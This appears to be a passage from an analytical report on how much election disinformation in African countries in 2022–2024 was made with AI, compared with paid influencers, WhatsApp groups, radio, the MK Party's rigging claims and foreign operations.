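Documented cases prove that people used AI in African campaigns, but they can't show how common it was. To measure that, researchers have to collect false items in a consistent way and count how many involved AI. South Africa's 2024 election has the most figures: 12 AI cases in 261 news articles, 7 AI items among about 250 complaints from the public, and 2 AI videos among 21 false items in Africa Check's archive. The news count doesn't give a share, and the other two give shares of different things, public complaints and archived false items.

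### Three South African counts

The 12 cases come from the German Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysts looked for them in 261 articles. Dividing 12 by 261 gives 4.6%, which doesn't measure the share of false content made with AI because the 261 are articles, not false items. If journalists had written twice as many stories about the same 12 cases, the percentage would have halved. Many of the 12 cases were jokes or experiments rather than campaign deception, and Van Damme and colleagues place a few of the incidents they found after polling day. AI content can also be accurate, as in a TikTok video reproduced by DFRLab in which an AI presenter named Zanele debunks a voting rumour on behalf of Africa Check.

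Almost identical numbers from India's 2024 election do give a share, because the AI cases are part of the total. Jacob reports that BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published 258 election-related fact-checks between March and May, of which 12 (4.7%) involved AI fabrications. Old or unrelated images and videos made up 43%.

The Institute for Security Studies' figure of 7 in 250 complaints to Real411 is 2.8%. If those complaints were a random sample from a much larger pool, the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%.

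The total number of complaints is uncertain. *Tracking Trends from Real411* (2024), the final report by Media Monitoring Africa, which runs the site, gives both 289 and 286. The organisation's interim report, presented on 31 May, two days after the vote, gave a total of about 200. Seven AI items would be 2.4% of 289 and 3.5% of 200.

Orange Farm News' *Media Monitoring Africa (MMA) flags over 300 cases of mis/disinformation* gives a much higher total, quoting MMA's head of programmes, Thandi Smith, as counting over 1,000 complaints. That total would reduce the AI share to 0.7%, but it may include many complaints unrelated to the election, because Real411 accepts them all year round.

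A complaint also does not establish that an item is false. Three reviewers with media, technical and legal expertise examine each complaint, and a senior staff member makes the final decision. They upheld 53% of the complaints about false information, or at most about 150. If all seven AI items were among those, AI's share of the upheld complaints would be about 5%. But the legal test requires false information meant to disrupt the election or to influence its conduct or outcome. An obviously comic deepfake could fail that test, so some of the AI items may have been dismissed. Neither of Media Monitoring Africa's reports gives the number of AI items among the upheld complaints.

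Finlay and colleagues collected Africa Check's fact-checks of election fakes from 11 April to 21 June 2024. They included only false content that unknown people had deliberately constructed for social media, and left out reviews of politicians' speeches and manifestos. Two of their 21 items (9.5%) were AI videos, the Trump endorsement and the Biden threat. Leaving out politicians' own false statements makes the AI share higher than it would be among all election falsehoods.

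With only 21 items, each one moves the share by almost five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from roughly 1% to 30%. Decisions about how to classify items and which to include matter just as much. Finlay and colleagues list the isiZulu recording attributed to Bheki Mtolo as a fake voice recording rather than as AI. Counting it as AI would raise the share to 14%. The Eminem clip, which circulated from February, isn't in the sample. Starting the sample earlier might have added it, but probably along with many fakes made without AI.

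Africa Check's staff told Finlay and colleagues that they had captured most of the fake content in the South African election. If so, sampling error matters less than the interval suggests, and the larger uncertainty is whether the staff saw a fair cross-section. The shares from Real411 and the archive are consistent because their ranges overlap. Some difference is also expected, since fact-checkers select prominent items while anybody can submit a complaint to Real411. Together, the shares suggest that somewhere between a fortieth and a tenth of the false content that South African monitors recorded was made with AI.

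### What the other items were

Nine of the 21 South African items made false claims about the election process, and all nine suggested that the results weren't credible. Neither of the two AI videos was among them. One item presented a video of Mozambicans registering for their own country's election as proof that the ANC was importing voters. Others claimed that the ink in polling station pens would evaporate, or that someone had found ballot papers already marked for the ANC. After the vote, footage of officials collecting special votes in the normal way circulated as evidence of ballot stuffing.

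Forgers also faked a letter on the metalworkers' union's letterhead telling members to vote for the MK Party, an internal Democratic Alliance memo about coalition talks, and a headline poster for The Star newspaper. Making these takes basic design software and some knowledge of how the originals look. Africa Check suggested that AI was scarce because the people who spread falsehoods were already doing well without it.

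According to DFRLab, people claimed on several platforms that the votes of anyone who stayed at home would automatically go to the ANC. This was one of the election's most persistent falsehoods, and it spread without even a forged document. The same rumour had appeared online by 2011, and the electoral commission denied it in 2019.

Kenya held its August 2022 election shortly before ChatGPT came out. Finlay and colleagues report 36 items of false content from that election in their methods section but analyse 34, and their Nigerian total drops from 49 to 48. Of the 34 Kenyan items, 25 carried stolen branding, and 21 of those imitated news organisations, with fake newspaper pages, television graphics and a Time magazine cover mocking the losing candidate. They suggest this was common because Kenyans trust the media more, and they found that Kenyan students did. Two other items were doctored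 videos, one with invented subtitles that made it seem William Ruto, the eventual winner, was threatening voters.

| Election | Sample period | Items analysed | Stolen branding | Real image or video misused | AI items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2022 | 42 days | 34 | 25 | 4 | No AI category |
| Nigeria 2023 | 56 days | 48 | 5 | 12 | No AI category |
| South Africa 2024 | 72 days | 21 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
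| Senegal 2024 | 29 days | 11 | 3 | 1 | No AI category |

*Source: Finlay and colleagues. An item can belong to more than one type, and some belong to none of those shown.*

The Nigerian sample covered the presidential and state elections of 2023. Of its 48 items, 23 were plain assertions with nothing added to make them look convincing, such as the claim that the central bank would shut down the banking system for the elections. Twelve misused a real picture or video, such as a photograph of a damaged helicopter in Kenya that supposedly belonged to President Buhari. Another eight impersonated somebody through fake social media accounts, invitations, a forged signature, an invented email exchange and an open letter attributed to a general who had died in 2017. None of the impersonations used a cloned voice or a deepfake video.

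Thirteen of the Nigerian items concerned the election process, ten drew on religious or ethnic tension, and seven raised the threat of violence. Most of the attacks targeted Tinubu, a Muslim, and Obi, the only Christian among the leading candidates. Atiku Abubakar, who came second, was rarely a target. Finlay and colleagues infer that religion drove this content more than the candidates' electoral strength did.

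Senegal's 11 items are too few for firm conclusions, and Finlay and colleagues regard them as only illustrative. Three were fake opinion polls, which may have been attractive because Senegalese law bans publishing polls during an election. They used the names or look of real institutions and gave conflicting results about who was ahead. Another item was an unverified leaked recording said to feature the voices of President Macky Sall, his party's candidate and two constitutional judges. If it was a voice clone, AI's share of the sample would be 9%, but nobody has shown that it was. The AI-translated speech by Ousmane Sonko is not among the 11.

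### Ghana, Namibia and Meta's figure

Ghana has the best record of a single election's final days. The three organisations in the Ghana Fact-checking Coalition ran monitoring rooms in Accra and Tamale from 4 to 11 December 2024. Asante reports that they logged 142 claims, peaking at 35 on election day, and published 101 fact-checks. In those, they rated 56.4% of the claims false and 17.9% misleading, about 75 items in total, and 20% true.

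The coalition did not publish a total for AI-made content. Its report lists three examples, all audio: the recording of Bawumia insulting voters and two of Mahama. These make up 3% of the published fact-checks and 4% of the false and misleading items. Both percentages are minimums, because Asante also mentions AI-made images without counting them.

Only 5.11% of the claims were in audio form, compared with about 40% for video and 29% for images. These percentages are consistent with a total of 137 claims, seven of them audio. If the three AI recordings were among those seven, AI was rare overall but accounted for nearly half of the claims in audio, the rarest format. Fact-checkers preparing for AI should perhaps concentrate on voice recordings, although seven clips from one week are slim evidence for a general rule.

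Namibian fact-checkers reached a different conclusion about their country's November 2024 election. Namibia Fact Check's *Countering #Elections2024 Mis- & Disinformation* (2025) concludes that AI-generated content "formed an important part of disinformation campaigns" throughout the election year. Namibia Fact Check is a project of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR). IPPR (2025) describes AI clips supporting the ruling party, SWAPO, that circulated from May 2024, including on WhatsApp. According to the newspaper The Namibian, the researchers found that people used AI mostly for smear campaigns, particularly in voice notes in WhatsApp groups.

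An "important part" could mean a tenth of the false items or a few items that attracted a lot of attention, so it can't be compared with the South African percentages. The difference between the two countries may still be partly real. Namibia has about three million people, and a handful of fakes could stand out more there than in South Africa. Namibia Fact Check also paid attention to messaging apps, and complaints and news reports capture little of what circulates on them.

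Meta published a lower figure than any of the fact-checkers. In December 2024 it said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during that year's major elections. South Africa was the only African country on Meta's list of those elections, and Meta gave no separate figure for it.

Meta's percentage compares political AI content with fact-checked misinformation on every subject, including health and scams. If a third of that misinformation was political, AI's share of the political part could be close to 3%, about the same as Real411's. The figure also depends on what Meta's fact-checking partners chose to rate on its platforms. It is plausible, although Meta had an interest in a low number.

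| Count | AI items | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Council on Foreign Relations, South Africa 2024 | 12 | No pool of false items | None |
| Real411, South Africa 2024 | 7 | About 250 complaints, true or false | 2.8% |
| Africa Check archive, South Africa 2024 (Finlay and colleagues) | 2 | 21 fabricated items | 9.5% |
| Ghana Fact-checking Coalition, December 2024 (Asante) | At least 3 | 101 published fact-checks | At least 3% |
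| BOOM, India 2024 (Jacob) | 12 | 258 election fact-checks | 4.7% |
| Meta, major elections of 2024 | Not published | All misinformation rated by its partners | Under 1% |

### Why the true share could be higher or lower

All of these counts include only content that someone noticed and reported. On Real411, 63% of complaints concerned posts on X and only 10% concerned WhatsApp, although the German Council on Foreign Relations cites a survey in which 84% of South Africans used WhatsApp. The breakdown may also be out of date, because Media Monitoring Africa printed identical percentages in its interim and final reports even though more than 80 complaints arrived in between.

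In 2024, journalists were looking for deepfakes and readers had heard about them, so people were more likely to report a deepfake of Biden than a misleading caption. That would make AI's share of complaints higher than its share of false content. But a convincing deepfake might go unreported because nobody would suspect it.

The strongest reason to think the counts are too low is that monitors can fail to recognise AI content. The recorded share is roughly the true share multiplied by the proportion of AI items that monitors recognise as AI. If 10% of false items involved AI and monitors recognised three in ten of those, they would record 3%. The known South African videos were easy to recognise, and nobody knows how many more convincing ones passed as genuine.

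For AI to have produced half of the items behind Real411's 2.8% figure, reviewers would have had to miss about 94% of the AI content. That is hard to believe for images and video, because fact-checkers found the originals of many of them. One was a 2022 photograph from Kenya, which can't be a 2023 AI fabrication. Missing that much is easier to believe for text. Nobody tested whether a chatbot had drafted the forged union statement or the Nigerian rumours, and fact-checkers have little reason to, because the claim is false either way. The counts are therefore reasonable for synthetic media but provide almost no evidence about AI writing.

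Fact-checkers can also overcount AI, as the uncertain detector score behind the Mahama verdict suggests. When a count includes only two or three AI items, one wrong verdict changes AI's share by a half or a third.

Archives also count claims rather than posts or viewers. A rumour copied ten thousand times leads to one fact-check, and so does a deepfake with 50 views if someone asks about it. The 171 fake accounts in Ghana posted nothing that fact-checkers could refute, so they could produce an enormous volume of posts without appearing on the coalition's list. AI's share of Ghana's propaganda posts on X was surely higher than 3%, but its share of what people read may have been lower.

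Private messages are hard to include in any count. Media Monitoring Africa notes that only a group's members can see what people post there, and warns that the difficulty of analysing video may hide further harmful content. Gondwe collected 22,384 messages from 6,283 users in South African WhatsApp groups. Such a collection is a better basis than a fact-check archive for estimating the share of false content made with AI, because it can include messages nobody has complained about. But the groups were politically active, and Gondwe sorted the messages with an AI-powered verification tool, whose errors would affect any share calculated from them. Every count also misses rumours spread by word of mouth, as a Nigerian fact-checker at Africa Check pointed out to Finlay and colleagues.

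The Ghanaian coalition recorded 19 claims about the Greater Accra region, 18 about Ashanti and none about four others, including Oti and Upper West. The coalition acknowledged that it had too few correspondents in the regions, so it may have missed claims about those four. Its monitors watched 30 radio, television and other traditional outlets, selected partly because earlier research had linked them to false and polarising stories. On social media they followed accounts that member organisations already regarded as troublemakers. These choices help fact-checkers find false claims quickly but make the results less representative.

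All of these archives probably also underrepresent false content in African languages. The coalition published its findings in 45 Ghanaian languages with the help of about 100 media outlets, but that doesn't show how many languages its monitors could follow. The Mtolo recording is the only South African item that Finlay and colleagues describe as being in isiZulu.

Monitors missed falsehoods in Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu, but their counts don't necessarily underestimate AI's share. Voice-cloning tools worked best in English at the time, so the missed falsehoods were probably made with AI less often than the English ones. If so, including them would lower the AI share. The effect could reverse as the tools improve in those languages, and monitors who don't read those languages would be slow to notice.

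DFRLab reports that before South Africa's vote, twelve social media research organisations asked platforms to open their data to researchers, after Meta and X had restricted access. With that data, they could have drawn a random sample of popular political posts and checked every one instead of relying on complaints.

### Did AI flood Nigeria's 2023 election?

Okolo's description of a deluge of AI content in Nigeria is hard to reconcile with the archive. If AI had made 10% of the fakes that reached Africa Check, the chance of finding none among 48 would have been about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the 48 are a random sample and that fact-checkers would have recognised AI media, but even if both assumptions are somewhat wrong, it's hard to see how fact-checkers could have identified no deepfakes in a flood of them.

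But the archive missed important items. The Atiku recording spread in the middle of the sampling period, yet Finlay and colleagues don't list it among the impersonations, nor do they list the videos of foreign celebrities endorsing Peter Obi. Other Nigerian fact-checkers examined the Atiku recording, and Africa Check may have left it to them. The sample therefore can't show that AI was absent, and a combined archive from all of Nigeria's fact-checkers would be a much better test.

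Catalogues of AI cases can't support the claim of a deluge either. Allen and Nehring collected more than 100 cases from Europe and Africa, but they included only AI disinformation, so their collection shows the variety of uses but not how common they were compared with other falsehoods. The most defensible conclusion is that several AI fakes circulated in Nigeria in 2023, some of them widely, among a much larger number of ordinary rumours, forgeries and reused pictures.

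### Has the share risen since 2024?

No organisation appears to have published a comparable share for an African election held in 2025 or 2026. Nyamwire and Iyer did not count the other false content, so their cases can't show a trend. The most useful recent evidence is from Africa Check, which judged in June 2026 that AI visuals were still the less common method, but this concerned migration in South Africa and Africa Check gave no numbers.

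AI's share has probably risen, because the tools have become better, cheaper and more familiar. The size of the increase is unknown and will be hard to measure from small archives. Suppose Africa Check collected another 21 items in a later South African election and found six made with AI instead of two. The share would have tripled from 9.5% to 29%, but if the true share had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in four (Fisher's exact test). The count would have to reach nine for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

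Nigeria's fact-checkers could measure the share of AI content better in the early 2027 vote by pooling their archives, recording the format and language of every item, and keeping confirmed AI content separate from suspected cases. They would also need to select items as they did in 2023, because searching specifically for deepfakes will turn up more of them even if their share has not changed.

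## Paid influencers, private messages, radio and other established channels

Only a small share of the false content that fact-checkers recorded was made with AI, so campaigners must have relied mainly on older methods. Parties could pay popular social media accounts, send messages through chains of WhatsApp groups, get a claim onto the radio or have their own leaders repeat it in public. Foreign governments used many of the same channels. Because these channels mostly deliver messages and AI produces them, AI can compete with the channels in some respects but only assist them in others.

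### Paid influencers in South Africa

A paid influencer is a social media user with a large following who promotes or attacks parties for money. The South African market is unusually well documented because the journalist Tabelo Timse, working with Kyle Findlay and Aldu Cornelissen of Murmur, persuaded some participants to talk. Daily Maverick's *Influence-for-hire trend is distorting public discourse, poses threat to foundations of democracy* (2024), published three days before the vote, describes a typical campaign. A brand or political client approaches an agency, which briefs several "mega influencers", often anonymous accounts with very large followings on X. They pass the job to "nano influencers", ordinary users with up to about 1,000 followers, who repost and like what they receive.

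One mega influencer said a campaign costs between R80,000 and R250,000 (about $4,300 to $13,500 in 2024) and that he demands at least half in advance. He then contacts five other mega influencers on WhatsApp, and each of them mobilises a network of nano influencers. The nano influencers get R100, a little over $5, through a mobile wallet or as phone credit after posting a screenshot of their repost in a WhatsApp group. He admitted that the nano influencers often know nothing about the campaign.

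These prices come from one anonymous man, but another influencer's earnings make them believable. According to Daily Maverick's *The powerful hidden hand of anonymous paid influencers* (2024), the second influencer made more than R250,000 from political campaigns before the 2024 election, although he played only a supporting role and the lead influencer received far more. He said he followed clients' instructions without evaluating their material and had signed non-disclosure agreements.

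The first influencer also said he recruits followers by offering, for example, R100 to everyone who reposts and follows him by 3 p.m. He gains followers all day, then publishes a screenshot of a payment without paying anybody. He sends the new followers private messages and adds them to his WhatsApp group.

The same team interviewed some of the people at the bottom of the chain for Daily Maverick's *Unseen foot soldiers* (2024). One man in Soweto had built up his account using a fast-food chain's free Wi-Fi. A woman with about 800 followers, who sells wigs and does nails, had been offered R250 by a local television influencer, and spent more than R100 on mobile data in a good week. The man said he judges whether a story is true by checking if it is trending. Anyone who pays to make a false claim trend could therefore mislead him without fabricating any evidence.

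To create a trend, influencers post early in the morning, when fewer people are awake and X's algorithm responds more strongly to a small group. Each writes an original post with the same new hashtag instead of reposting one message. The researchers saw this pattern on 3 May 2024 in a campaign that attacked the Democratic Alliance (DA) and favoured ActionSA, a smaller opposition party. Other signs of payment are similar wording across accounts and sudden political posts from an account that normally discusses television or fashion. Many of the accounts went back to celebrity gossip within weeks of the vote.

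Such patterns are good evidence of coordination but don't show who the client was. ActionSA denied paying influencers to attack any party, and Daily Maverick acknowledged that it had no evidence the party had paid. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that one influencer for hire gave his tweets for ActionSA as an example of his paid work, and the party again denied it. A wealthy supporter or an agency working for someone else could also have paid, and the use of agencies lets politicians claim that they knew nothing.

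Mega influencers change allegiances quickly. Van Damme and colleagues saw the same ones promote one party and attack another, then swap the two in a later campaign. In March 2024, the owner of one account claimed to be an EFF member who could not be bought. Daily Maverick (2026) considers this unlikely, because research has shown that the account is one of several that run paid campaigns. However, many mega influencers sympathise with the EFF and promote it for free, so a pro-EFF post from a known paid influencer may be sincere.

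Prices were similar in Kenya, where influencers could earn up to $7,000 for generating a single hashtag during the 2022 election, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Elections will reveal SA's exposure to digital influence as a service*. The market has also spread across borders. In the institute's *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks*, a leading South African influencer described provoking Kenyans on X with nationalist insults to gain followers from the argument. He said he was trying the same in Botswana, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

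The business was still active before South Africa's November 2026 local elections. Cornelissen (2026) reported in *Asylum backlash puts anti-foreigner movement back on top as courts reshape election* that suspected undisclosed campaigns were increasingly targeting individual politicians.

### How a map of X shows political communities

Interviews show how the business works, and a map of interactions can show which political communities its accounts belong to. Van Damme and colleagues mapped the discussion of the election on X from 29 April to 4 June 2024. Each dot on the map is an account, and larger dots are more influential accounts. Two dots are linked when one account reposts or mentions the other. An algorithm then groups accounts that interact mostly with each other into communities.

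Van Damme and colleagues don't name the algorithm they used to find communities, but many such algorithms look for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if the same accounts had linked at random. Suppose 80 of 100 links fall inside two equally active communities. Random linking would put about 50 there, so the modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A value near zero would mean that the supposed communities hardly exist.

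Four of the main communities supported the EFF, President Ramaphosa's wing of the ANC, the DA and the MK Party, and another opposed immigration. EFF supporters were far more prominent on the map than the party's 9.5% of the vote would suggest. Van Damme and colleagues trace the paid influencer industry to the EFF community, where young members learned to promote the party and later sold their skills. The Institute for Security Studies found a similar imbalance in a sample of 1.2 million items from X and over 177,000 from Facebook, where MK and EFF supporters were the most vocal.

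The MK Party's online community existed before the party launched in December 2023. Murmur's *How South Africa's MK Party continues the Guptabot legacy* compares the accounts that interacted before and after the launch, and shows that an established pro-Zuma community switched from pro-EFF hashtags to MK ones almost overnight. Findlay told van Tilburg, in *An expert analysis of info ops online in 2024 elections*, that the MK Party relied on this community, while it was mostly other parties that used paid influencers. However, his work with Van Damme lists paid-style campaigns in favour of the MK Party too.

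A link on a map like this records interaction, not agreement, so a user who mentions Julius Malema only to insult him is still linked to him. The map doesn't show payments. It also covers only X, which has fewer South African users than several other platforms, although politicians and journalists gather there.

### Nigeria and Ghana

A BBC investigation reported in January 2023 that Nigerian parties had also secretly paid influencers to spread falsehoods about opponents before that year's election, using cash, gifts, contracts and promises of political appointments. A promised appointment leaves no payment to trace, so the cost of these campaigns is even harder to establish than in South Africa.

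In Ghana, some partisan accounts posed as news outlets. Fact-Check Ghana's investigation, which MyJoyOnline republished, began with a flyer from October 2023, after a dam spillage had displaced about 31,000 people. An account called Daily Insights GH claimed that John Mahama had said the president neglected the victims because they were Ewes, and had asked, "Are Ewes not human beings too?" Mahama denied saying it. A repost by a former official of his party received 14,000 views.

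Another account copied the name and colours of the Daily Guide newspaper but had only 96 followers by June 2024. A third, linked to the governing party, published an item with Fact-Check Ghana's logo.

Fact-Check Ghana traced the pro-Bawumia network around the account Kwaku Brown by searching for the earliest use of each hashtag, then mapping who reposted whom. This method identifies who started a hashtag in public, but it would miss an organiser who only sends instructions on WhatsApp.

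### WhatsApp groups

Parties commonly organise WhatsApp groups in the same way as their canvassers. A central team posts a message in a group of regional coordinators, who forward it to district or ward groups, whose members pass it on to family, church and neighbourhood groups. People in those last groups receive it from someone they know instead of from a party. WhatsApp allows up to 1,024 people in a group. If 200 coordinators each run a group of 250 people, a message can reach 50,000 phones in two steps.

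Researchers can't observe this directly, because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. It also has no public feed to search. Researchers mainly see groups that admit strangers, like some of Gondwe's, and messages that someone doubted enough to send to a fact-checker.

One message that did become public claimed that the ANC had "been sold for R150-million", and that the Oppenheimer family and the businessman Johann Rupert had bought a coalition between the ANC and the DA. It circulated days after the 2024 vote with the byline "News Reporter" and a forged attribution to the Mail & Guardian. Daily Maverick's *Disinformation nation* (2024) attributes the message to the pro-Zuma camp because it repeats that camp's arguments about coal power. This is a reasonable guess, but anyone familiar with those arguments could have written the message.

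People often forward messages without checking them. In a survey for South Africa's electoral commission, only 18% said they regularly verified election information before liking, sharing or reposting it, according to allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026).

### Radio, word of mouth and the HIV rumour

Radio has the largest regular news audience in Africa, and a single listener can bring an online claim to that audience. Ohamadike reports that community stations often receive audio clips by WhatsApp and sometimes play them unverified during call-in programmes. Callers can also repeat a claim on air. People without smartphones hear it there or when a passenger plays a voice note aloud in a minibus, usually without an account name, caption or date to help them check it.

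During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines named individual Tutsis on air and directed killers to roadblocks. The fear that stations will broadcast AI-made clips is less well supported than the danger of radio itself, as there seems to be no documented case from the campaigns of 2023 and 2024. Radio would be the cheapest way for a forger to reach rural voters, and such a broadcast could have gone unnoticed because call-in programmes are rarely transcribed.

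CommBox's *Tackling Disinformation, Information Manipulation and Interference in Four African Elections* describes a rumour in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that discouraged participation without relying on a recording. People claimed that the government had designed biometric voter registration to expose who had HIV. Biometric registration uses features such as fingerprints and photographs, which cannot reveal an infection, but anyone afraid of exposure had a strong reason to stay away even if they thought the rumour was probably false.

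A rumour like this can keep a person from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate. It also spreads easily by word of mouth because it fits in one sentence. CommBox does not estimate how many Congolese failed to register because of it, and doing so would be hard because distance, queues and insecurity also kept people away.

### The MK Party's campaign against the count

The most prominent false claim in South Africa's 2024 election came from the MK Party, which said that the electoral commission was rigging the vote. Researchers call this campaign the party's "Big Lie" because it resembles Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 American election.

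Between 1 and 17 March, the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change (CABC), a South African research organisation, found MK-aligned accounts on X working together to discredit the electoral commission. Some alleged that Ramaphosa had invited the United Nations and the United States in ahead of a civil war, and some called for drones to track the ballot boxes. allAfrica's *Will South Africa's Voters Survive the Disinformation Deluge?* (2024) summarised the findings on 26 March, two months before polling day.

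The campaign intensified on the last weekend before the vote. MK members entered the commission's storage sites at Chesterville and Hammarsdale in KwaZulu-Natal, then posted photographs and videos of ballot boxes as evidence of theft. The Cape Argus (2024) reported the party spokesman's claim that a suspicious truck had brought about 400 ballot boxes and scanners to Hammarsdale, allegedly for ANC members.

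The commission replied that it was storing materials for the special votes due to start on Monday 27 May. According to Daily Maverick (2024), police escorted its delivery trucks and guards watched the sites around the clock. The pictures were genuine but came with a false explanation.

More claims followed the vote. On the morning of 31 May, the public results boards went blank for about two hours, and the party treated this as a sign of manipulation. On 2 June its official X account posted a video of supposed rigging in "this election", but a fact-check carried by allAfrica found that the video had been on TikTok before the election. A video from 3 June showed boxes of "uncounted" votes, which the commission identified as resealed boxes in its warehouse, according to allAfrica's *Zero evidence video shows boxes of 'hidden', 'uncounted' votes*.

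The MK Party then announced that 9.3 million votes were missing. De Villiers (2024), in *How to finesse the Zuma farce*, pointed out that only about 16 million people had voted, so the missing votes would have equalled 58% of the total. The results were also close to those of independent polls, which had put the ANC at 40.2% to 43.4% and the MK Party at 8.4% to 14.4%. The official results gave the ANC about 40% and the MK Party 14.6%, more than any of those polls had predicted for it. Polls can't exclude small-scale fraud, but these are strong evidence against fraud on the scale the party alleged.

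In Daily Maverick's *DisInfo Central* (2024), Findlay reports more than 150,000 social media posts about the commission and vote rigging. The figure probably includes posts that rejected the claim, because his team searched for terms such as "rigged" and "stolen" alongside the commission's name. The main promoters of the rigging claim on X were MK supporters and pro-EFF accounts, including known paid influencers, although the EFF itself accepted the results at first.

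Van Damme and colleagues credit researchers with "pre-bunking" the campaign, which means warning people about a false claim before it spreads. The CABC report shows that there was a warning, but there is no evidence on how many voters heard it or whether it made them more sceptical. Van Damme and colleagues also say that the MK Party lost conviction because its strong result gave it a stake in the system, but this fits poorly with what the party did next.

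The party fought the result in court for more than two years. According to the commission's lawyer, the Constitutional Court dismissed one application, another failed for lack of a basic case, and the party withdrew a third. By June 2026 the party had narrowed its argument to the blank results boards, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The commission answered that the fault occurred when results were transferred to the public display and had not affected capturing, counting or verification.

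On 25 September 2026 the Electoral Court rejected the MK party's reasoning and evidence as "not sound", according to Cotterell's *Electoral Court rules that MK party's 2024 election case is 'flawed'* (2026). In November the party said it respected the rulings, which had absolved the commission, according to SurgeZirc SA's *MK Party And IEC Settle Legal Dispute Over Election* (2026). Bizcommunity's *A belief vs a real dispute* reports that rigging claims still continued online after that month's local elections.

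### Russian and other foreign operations

In March 2024, Daily Maverick (2024) reported that the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department, had counted 189 known disinformation campaigns targeting at least 39 African countries. The centre linked six of the 11 campaigns in South Africa to the Kremlin, two to the Chinese Communist Party and three to domestic political actors. The count does not measure how many people any campaign reached, and the centre's affiliation could lead it to look harder for Russian and Chinese campaigns than for Western ones.

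The evidence of Russian involvement in South Africa's 2024 election is mostly indirect. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that CABC and Murmur had identified three X accounts that acted as bridges between a Russian online community and South African ones. One belonged to IOL, the news site of Independent Media, a large newspaper group. A bridge account interacts with both communities, so it can carry stories from one to the other. Its owner may do this for pay, out of agreement with Russia or to attract readers, and a map of these interactions can't show which.

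A prominent South African influencer made a more direct claim. He told the Institute for Security Studies that Russian agents had given him ready-made material to destabilise the country during the election and paid him up to R50 for each post he liked. The institute could not verify this. He had reason to exaggerate his importance, but his story is plausible because he is a leading online figure.

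Because the MK Party is close to Russia, some researchers suspect that Russia helped with its rigging claims. Van Damme and colleagues think the campaign probably benefited from Russian training, know-how or resources, but concede that the evidence is circumstantial. Accounts in the party's community used Russian symbols and words in their profiles, and Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla allegedly took part in a Russian online campaign in 2022. Neither point shows that Russia was involved in the 2024 claims, and a party led by a former president could probably have made them without foreign help.

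Russia and China can also operate openly in South Africa. Both supported the struggle against apartheid, and Van Damme and colleagues argue that they can use diplomatic and party links there instead of the covert methods they would need in Europe. A Chinese consortium owns roughly 30% of Independent Media. But Chinese state media have struggled to attract audiences, and a study of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between 2017 and 2021 found that people preferred local stations and Western broadcasters.

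Hiring local accounts can make a foreign message seem local. In 2025, 46 South African accounts on X attacked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, for declining a ceasefire proposed by Russia. DFRLab's *South African influencers-for-hire attack Zelenskyy for declining Victory Day ceasefire* (2025) found that 29 of them described themselves as influencers and at least four had links to an influencer marketplace. This suggests a paid campaign, but the accounts' profiles don't show who ordered it, and it didn't concern an African election.

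Russian operators who used ChatGPT, such as those behind the Manuel Godsin articles, were easier to trace because OpenAI had records of their work. An operator who pays influencers through an agency leaves no such record with a technology company.

### How AI compares

Foreign operations can use any of the channels in the table, so they don't have a row of their own.

| Channel | Cost | Reach | Source of credibility | Ease of detection |
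|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid influencers | R80,000 to R250,000 per campaign in South Africa | Large followings, mainly on X | Looks like a familiar account's own opinion | Coordination is visible, the client rarely is |
| WhatsApp groups | Organisers' time and mobile data | Unknown | A friend or relative forwards the message | Very hard from outside |
| Radio and word of mouth | Often nothing | Includes people who are offline | A known presenter or neighbour repeats it | Hard, with few transcripts |
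| A party's own rigging claims | Very low | Over 150,000 posts, plus news coverage | A party leader vouches for it, sometimes with real footage | Easy |
| AI-made video and audio | Free or a cheap subscription | Up to hundreds of thousands of views | A famous face or voice | Easy for crude videos, harder for audio |
| AI-written accounts | A chatbot and an operator's time | Mostly other fake accounts in the known cases | Apparent numbers of supporters | Possible when operators are careless |

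AI clearly makes content cheaper to produce. *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Tom Gshlain, a researcher at CABC, told an event in October 2026 that low-cost tools let malicious actors deceive large numbers of people. But a message still needs an audience, as the Rybar tweets showed. Suppose half of a R250,000 budget goes to nano influencers at R100 each. That buys 1,250 reposts from real people whose friends follow them. A chatbot could write 1,250 posts for almost nothing, but new fake accounts would have few genuine followers to read them.

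AI-written accounts are therefore a poor substitute for paid influencers, at least in the known cases. They could do some of the work of nano influencers, who mostly repost, but they can't easily replace mega influencers, who spent years building their audiences with gossip and jokes.

The older channels are also more credible, because people tend to trust a message that comes from a relative or a local presenter, whoever made it. A deepfake of Joe Biden has to persuade viewers that the event happened, and many South African viewers could see that it had not. AI would be most effective if forgers combined a cloned voice with a trusted channel, as they appear to have done on WhatsApp in Ghana and Namibia.

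AI could also make paid campaigns harder to detect by rewording posts as it did for the Rwandan operators. In the days before South Africa's vote, one account using the hashtag #Dontstealourvotes accused the DA several times in quick succession of hiding ballots in a car. One version called it "a disquieting sign of electoral manipulation" and another "a scandalous breach of public trust". The stiff phrasing and regular variation look like a chatbot's work, but nobody seems to have tested the posts, and Daily Maverick treated them only as a sign of an orchestrated campaign. If AI did write them, it was helping to repeat a claim that the MK Party was already spreading by other means.

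AI would have added little to many of the most damaging claims. The HIV rumour did not depend on an image, and a Ghanaian flyer with an invented quotation could stir ethnic resentment without an imitation of Mahama's voice. Fabricated footage might have weakened the MK Party's case, because fact-checkers could have exposed it by finding a visual error or the original clip. The pictures of ballot boxes were real, so the commission had to explain how it stores and transports the boxes, a slower task than exposing a fake.

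## Surveys and experiments on beliefs, trust and votes

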